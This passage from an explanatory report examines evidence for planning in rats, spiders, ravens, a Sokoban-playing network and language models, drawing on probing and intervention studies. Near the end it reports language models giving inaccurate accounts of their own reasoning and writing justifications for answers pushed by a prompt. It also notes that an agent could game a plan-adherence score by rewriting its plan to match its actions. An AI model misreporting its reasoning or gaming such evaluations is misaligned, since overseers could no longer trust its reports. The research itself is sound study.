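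In an exploratory analysis of the phone game, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* found that people who relied more on model-free learning in the two-step task were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, and that model-based learning was related to neither outcome. The two tests evidently don't measure the same thing, so a high "model-based" score on the two-step task is weak evidence that someone plans in other situations.

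### Brain activity that runs ahead of the animal

Brain recordings might reveal a plan more directly. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if it were running along a path. According to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a sequence covers a whole path in about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Some sequences replay past journeys, while others trace paths ahead of the animal.

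In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster published the best-known evidence for sequences of place-cell firing that lead towards a goal. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 small wells. The food appeared in a "home" well on every other trial and in an unpredictable well on the trials between. The home well changed each day. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path from its current position to the home well, and the rat then tended to take a similar path. This happened even when the rat had not made that journey before, so the sequence was not simply a record of an earlier journey.

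Such a sequence closely resembles a plan because it depends on the goal and the current position, and covers several places along the way. But a plan must also help cause the actions that follow, and a recording can't show that. The rat might already have picked its direction by some other means, with the hippocampus registering the result or strengthening a memory of the area.

The sequence also need not come from a stored route. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* presents a model that stores no individual routes but produces sequences towards a goal from a memory of the goal and a map of the surroundings. These sequences include new paths across familiar ground and are useful for navigation. If a rat's brain works like this, it may form a route when it needs one and keep it only briefly.

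Moving barriers is a stronger test, because a sequence based only on straight-line distance would run through them. In 2022 John Widloski and Foster changed the barriers in an arena and found that the sequences went around them, while most place cells kept their preferred places. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, rats ran on a track where a 150-centimetre detour unexpectedly replaced a 50-centimetre section, and many place cells changed where they were active. The brain clearly registers the change of route in both cases, but it is not yet obvious why the place-cell map changed so much in only one.

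Evidence from damage to the hippocampus is mixed. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes a study by Gordon Winocur and colleagues in which rats learned their way around an environment two weeks before an operation that damaged the hippocampus. When a barrier later blocked their way, healthy rats quickly switched to the next-best route, but the operated rats often did not, and some of their errors lasted for days. The operated rats still moved purposefully towards the goal and did much better than rats that first saw the environment after the operation. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new paths to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus, so at least some new routes don't depend on hippocampal sequences.

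In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interfered with the sequences as they happened, by detecting the bursts of brain activity that accompany them and interrupting these with brief electrical pulses. The rats made more mistakes when they had to choose the next arm of a maze by remembering which one they had last visited, but not when they only had to return to the centre. This shows that something in those bursts contributes to good choices, but it may not be the sequences about upcoming routes, because the pulses also removed sequences about the past.

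In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found evidence that sequences of hippocampal activity in rats may reflect past experience more than upcoming choices. As the rats prepared to choose an arm of a maze, the sequences did not consistently represent the arm they were about to visit. The sequences more often represented arms where the rats had found food earlier or had not been for a while. To test whether a sequence works as a plan, an experimenter would have to change its content, for instance from the left arm to the right, and see whether the rat then went right.

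### *Portia*'s detour

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, provides some of the best behavioural evidence for planning. These spiders have excellent eyesight and very small brains. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) note in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that even much larger spiders are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion for a person.

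*Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes how Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested whether a jumping spider could choose a detour in advance. The spider starts on a pedestal from which it can see two trays, one with prey in it. It can reach each tray only by climbing a bent metal rod, whose base may be on the far side of the arena from the prey. The spider looks around for some time, fixing its main eyes on one object after another. Then it climbs down, loses sight of the prey, and heads for the rod that leads to it, even if it must first walk away from the prey.

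In a later version described by Cross and colleagues, the experimenters took the prey away once the spider had left its tower, so that nothing at the end of either walkway could guide it. Even so, 251 spiders (94%) chose the correct walkway and only 15 the wrong one. Each spider did the task once and had no training, which excludes trial and error and makes a learned habit very unlikely.

Other jumping spiders share this ability with *Portia*. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test of 15 jumping spider species that eat other spiders, and all 15 chose the correct route more often than expected by chance. It concludes that the spiders keep an action plan in working memory, the short-term store that holds information during a task.

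The best alternative is that the spider remembers only the place where the walkway begins. From the tower, it can trace the walkway by eye from the prey back to its base. It would then remember the position of that base, walk there and follow the walkway wherever it goes. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* itself notes that the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. The remembered place would be one subgoal, like the destination stored by Brooks's robot Allen, and after reaching it the spider could simply react to the walkway underfoot.

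Even on this explanation, the spider, unlike the *Sphex* wasp in the popular story, forms a subgoal from a new scene, and that subgoal controls its movements after the prey is out of view. Whether this is a plan depends on whether the spider also stores what to do after it reaches the base. Experimenters could test this with a walkway that has a second fork, where the spider can see from the tower which branch is correct but cannot tell once it reaches the fork. A spider that remembered only the base would choose at random at the second fork.

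Cross and colleagues go further and call *Portia* a "Popperian creature", Dennett's term for an animal that solves a problem in its head before it acts. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that what we know of an animal's brain and way of life should determine which explanation we start from. *Portia* hunts dangerous and varied prey, so on that approach it is reasonable to start from a fairly complex explanation. That may be fair, but it concerns how likely complex cognition is in general and doesn't help decide whether *Portia* remembers one place or a sequence of places.

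### Ravens, tokens and learned value

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath claimed in 2017 that ravens plan for the future as flexibly as apes. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, describes their procedure. The ravens first learned to drop a stone into an apparatus for food, and to give a bottle cap, or token, to a person in exchange for food. They also handled several other objects that never earned them anything. In the tests, a raven chose one object from a tray that held the useful one and three useless ones, and could use it only after a delay of 15 minutes or, in another experiment, 17 hours.

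Choosing at random would have been correct 25% of the time. The ravens did far better, and usually chose the stone or the token even when the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath took this as evidence of planning and self-control.

Lind tested whether associative learning could produce the same choices. His model keeps two kinds of memory. The first, v, is the strength of the tendency to perform an action on seeing some object. The second, w, is the value that the object itself has acquired. After each action, both move a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever comes next:

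change in v = 0.2 × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = 0.2 × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what comes next, such as food, and w′ is its acquired value. Acquired value lets learning spread backwards from the food, so the person who gives it becomes valuable, and so does a token that leads to the person. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it is why a trained dog will work for the sound of a clicker.

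In the model, the large reward has a value of 6 and the small one 2. The first exchange raises the person's value from 0 to 1.2, and after five exchanges it reaches 4.03. The tendency to take the token then rises towards the person's value, going from 1 to about 5.98 over the ravens' 35 practice exchanges, ignoring the small penalties Lind assigns to actions. After five unrewarded experiences with a useless object, the tendency to take it falls from 1 to 0.33.

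Lind's model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>v</sup>. With the small reward at its full value of 2, the chance of taking the token is

e<sup>5.98</sup> / (e<sup>5.98</sup> + e<sup>2</sup> + 3e<sup>0.33</sup>) ≈ 0.97

The simulated raven chooses the token over the small reward without predicting the exchange. The delay before the exchange matters little because what the raven has learned is held in long-term memory. When the raven later sees the person, another learned response makes it hand over the token.

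A simpler model with v alone cannot do this. Picking up the token never leads directly to food, so the simulated raven gradually stops picking it up and learns to take the small reward instead. The experiments therefore count against the simplest kind of stimulus–response learning, which researchers often have in mind when they reject association as an explanation.

Lind ran the full model through the ravens' tests and through a similar study of bonobos and orangutans by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. The model reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' higher success rate, which he attributes to their longer practice and their experience with the useless objects. But it did worse than the real ravens with the stone, perhaps because it began with none of their earlier experience. It did better than the apes in an experiment where they did not have to use the tool to get the reward,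 and where they returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials.

Mulcahy and Call designed that experiment to try to rule out conditioning, so the simulation's poor fit to it matters. But the result is hard to judge because two of the four apes never tried to solve the problem. Lind also points out that a larger penalty for the behaviour would bring the simulation closer to the apes' results.

Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas for which evolution has not specially prepared it. Lind's model satisfies this definition although it cannot simulate outcomes. It does not plan by this report's definition, because it never compares the results of different actions. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object to trade for food later, accepts that the apes may have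 picked the object only because they had so often received rewards for it.

The method used with rats could help separate the explanations. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they cannot learn during the test. An experimenter could also feed a raven its favourite reward until it lost interest, then offer it a choice between the token and a small piece of a different food. Lind's simulated raven would take the token, because the token's acquired value would still be high, whereas a raven that looked ahead to the exchange would take the food.

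## Evidence from artificial agents

It is very hard to change the content of a rat's place-cell sequence and see whether the rat's route changes. The same kind of test is much easier in an artificial neural network, because the activity of each unit is a number. An experimenter can record every number, change some of them and run the network again from the same starting point.

### Reading activity and changing it

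A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's internal activity. Suppose an agent on the grid sometimes takes the top route from (2,3) and sometimes the bottom one. The experimenter records its activity at (2,3) on many runs and labels each record with the route the agent went on to take. A linear probe then learns a set of weights for each route k and computes a score

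score(k) = w<sub>k</sub> · g

where g is the list of activities and w<sub>k</sub> the list of weights. The route with the higher score is the probe's prediction. If the probe predicts well on new runs, the activity contains information about the agent's next moves.

A probe that predicts an agent's later actions does not establish that the agent has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, but the model only has to add 2 each time. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, as a person could by looking at a map of the maze. Experimenters guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes that receive only the network's input. Even then, a probe may detect information that the network never uses.

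An intervention tests whether the network uses a plan apparently stored in its activity. The experimenter may set some of the activity to zero, add a pattern to it ("steering") or replace it with activity from another run ("patching"). If the activity at (2,3) holds a plan for the top route, replacing it with activity from a run along the bottom should send the agent along the bottom. The behaviour has to change in the way the experimenter predicted, because damage would also change it in some way. Random changes of the same size to the activity should not produce the predicted behaviour.

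### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues (2024) had found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, but they did not investigate whether it could plan more generally.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the puzzle may become unsolvable. Good players therefore have to think about where a push will lead.

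The network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, and it learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and this memory carries over from one move to the next. The network updates its memory three times before each move, in steps called "ticks".

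Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square, so they trained probes to read, for each square, whether and from which direction the player would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would later push a box off it. Each probe chose among four directions and "never", and the experimenters took the correct answers from what the network went on to do.

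If an agent is about to take the top route on the grid with the pocket, the labels would be "from the left" at (2,3), "from below" at (2,2) and (2,1), "from the left" along the rest of the top row, and "from above" at (5,2) and (5,3). Every other cell would be labelled "never". A policy would specify an action for those cells too, so a network that holds this kind of pattern has information about one particular route.

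The probes, which each used just the 32 numbers for one square, did far better than probes that received only the board. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped. The network therefore seems to store information about each square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

Bush and colleagues then read the probes at successive ticks and moves to see how the routes formed. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which can examine far fewer cells than searching from one end. On an open grid, 221 cells lie within ten moves of a starting point. Two searches that start ten moves apart and meet halfway cover 61 cells each, or 122 in all.

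In some games the network first marked a short but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on selected examples and because a route can change without the network having predicted that the first one would fail.

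The network also solves some puzzles only when it has extra time. The experimenters made it stand still for the first five moves, which gave it 15 more ticks before it acted. Across 1,000 games, the routes decoded from its memory during this time became steadily better predictions of what it later did. Bush and colleagues also checked copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training, and found that those with the most readable routes gained the most from extra time.

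For the interventions, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. The experimenters added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. In one set of 200 levels the player itself had two routes, and in the other set a box did. The table gives the success rates, with those for random patterns of similar size in brackets:

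| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% (34%) | 56% (32%) |
| 2 | 90% (30%) | 73% (31%) |
| 3 | 99% (28%) | 81% (4%) |

The results are very strong for the player's own route but weaker for boxes, especially in the first layer, where the network took the long route in little more than half of the levels. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also detected a new route through squares where the experimenters had not intervened, so the network seems to have built a new plan around the change.

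This state meets this report's definition of a plan. It specifies several future actions, the network forms it from the positions of the boxes and targets, and changing it changes what the network does. How long the network keeps a plan is less certain. The experimenters added the "never" patterns again at every move, so the network may rebuild much of its plan each time, as a model predictive controller does.

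The network's design probably made planning easier to learn, because each layer has a memory laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, its layers compute new activity, and a mechanism called attention lets them use the activity at earlier tokens. A plan formed at one point in the text could therefore stay there and guide the words that follow.

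Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for stored plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have started a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it.

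To make the model's activity easier to read, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of it. This network's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" feature had also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

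They also inserted words that the model had not chosen. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting a feature for "green" made the model write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the couplet about the carrot, the intervention worked only at the line-break token.

Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of planning than inserting "green", because it removes something the model had produced by itself. A model that doesn't normally choose words in advance might still be able to write towards a word that someone forces on it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation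 for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

A target word is a single subgoal, like the destination stored by Brooks's robot Allen. The experiments show that the target influences the words leading up to it, but not that the model also stores those words in advance. By the definition used here, a target word is not quite a plan.

### Planning and model size

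Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out:

1. **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin active at the word "Texas" might meet the first condition. It would probably not meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

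One study tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. Every model did well when the right article was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did progressively better, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

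Inability to find the noun does not fully explain why the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fail. In a similar task with numbers, models that could calculate that one dog was left still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Features for words like "accountant" affected the models' choice of article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism for "is 1 dog", which is harder to regard as a single unit for the model than "an accountant". A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", was less successful.

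The results for couplets were mostly negative. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition. To test the second, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written with and without this change, then had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often in each set, so the earlier words in the changed lines had not made that rhyme more likely.

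These models seem to begin the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. But in a small minority of couplets, the larger models showed signs of planning a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on language models to plan. During this training, the model predicts each word of a text that somebody else has written. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training by reward may create more pressure to plan, because an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. The Sokoban network learned this way.

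Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity at a single token of a new first line. Most models then wrote second lines with the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

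To test whether the second line's earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply that word again. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The rates were similar when the experimenters' intervention, rather than the first line, determined the new rhyme. This makes it less likely that the results came from the couplet's subject, which could have had an effect because a first line about the night makes a second line about light more likely. All 23 models also switched between "a" and "an" when steered towards a different answer to a question.

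Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement. The studies also differed in their interventions and in how they tested the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested whether those words favour the rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether words written under steering suit the new rhyme better than the original words do. The first test could detect a weak influence that the second misses.

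### Information that a model holds but does not use

The location of the intervention also matters. If an experimenter changes the activity at the last word of the first line, the model may later attend to that word and find a different sound to rhyme with. This requires no plan, since it is much like editing the first line. If changing the activity at the line break alters the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line.

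Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places. They distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme unusually well, from a "causally active planning site", where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could decode information about the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at each place with activity from a couplet with another rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer:

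| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All the models had information at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. In Gemma, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The other models could look back at the first line whenever necessary, much as Brooks's can-collecting robot sensed its surroundings instead of storing a record of them.

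The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, but the contrast is too large to be due to sampling chance. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in one other model, Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui note that further experiments are needed to tell whether Gemma-3-27B normally gets the rhyme from the line break or does so only when researchers have inserted a new rhyme there.

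These models are small by 2026 standards. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so the negative results may not hold for the largest models now in use.

### An agent's mistakes and its internal map

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have no goal, or it may have a goal but an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining both behaviour and internal activity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one move.

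The model looked fairly goal-directed judging by its behaviour alone. On empty grids, all its moves were on a shortest route, but on the most maze-like grids only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys are usually worth collecting in the games described in its training text.

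Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, locating the agent and the goal roughly but many walls poorly. About 82% of the model's moves were optimal on these reconstructed maps, including 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. Many apparent failures may therefore come from a faulty map, though some of the matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

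A second probe was used to predict the next ten moves at once from the model's activity. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had written its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in about 7% of cases. Guessing among the four directions would do this 0.1% of the time. But an agent heading for the bottom right corner mostly moves down or right, and guessing between those two would succeed 3% of the time. The evidence for a plan five moves long is therefore weaker than the comparison with four-way guessing suggests.

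The interventions largely failed. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. Replacement had an effect only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the move. Arghal and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the representations and the behaviour. The model may have a plan that their interventions missed, but so far the evidence for one is much weaker than in Sokoban.

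This study partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about measuring goals, because internal evidence can help explain why an agent that seems to have a goal fails to reach it. However, the experimenters assumed which goal the agent had, and their method would not easily find a goal they had not thought of.

### Plans written in text

Many language-model agents write out a plan before they act, and the text stays in the model's input at every later step. Whether it counts as an internal state depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the text is part of the agent's memory, it is a plan as long as it helps cause the actions that follow. An experimenter can test for this influence without probes by changing the text and checking whether the actions change.

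*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyses 21,120 runs of programming agents, covering four language models and eight variations of a plan. The agents receive a description of a software fault and have to find and repair it. A plan for this might be to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code and run the tests.

Agents with the standard plan repaired more faults than agents without one. Periodic reminders of the plan made agents depart from it less often and could improve their success. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or which they applied inconsistently.

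This experiment compares acting on a written plan with deciding what to do along the way, but the agents did not write the plans. The benefit may come from the experimenters' knowledge of how to repair software, in which case an agent that wrote its own plan might gain much less. The agents also needed reminders, which suggests that a plan can lose its influence during a run even though the agent still has the text.

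*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a way to score how closely agents follow the plans they declare. An evaluator receives the goal, the plan and a record of the agent's actions, and checks which planned steps the agent completed. Failing the task does not lower the score, and retries and extra actions lower it only if they replace a planned step. If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator judges later actions against the new version.

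That is a fair way to treat an agent that replans, but a high score does not show that the plan guided the actions. An agent that always runs the tests after changing code will do so whether or not its plan mentions them. An agent would also get a perfect score if it rewrote its plan before each step to match what it was about to do anyway.

There is evidence that what a model writes about its own thinking can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Internally, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a prompt pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the model had probably chosen the answer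 before writing the reasoning.

A programming agent cannot settle everything beforehand in this way, because its later actions depend on files it has not yet read. An experimenter could test how far the agent's written plan guides it by adding to the plan a harmless step that no agent would otherwise take, such as saving the test results under an odd name, and checking whether the agent does it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand's use of poor plans is a rough version of this test, because a poor plan would do little harm to an agent that ignored it.
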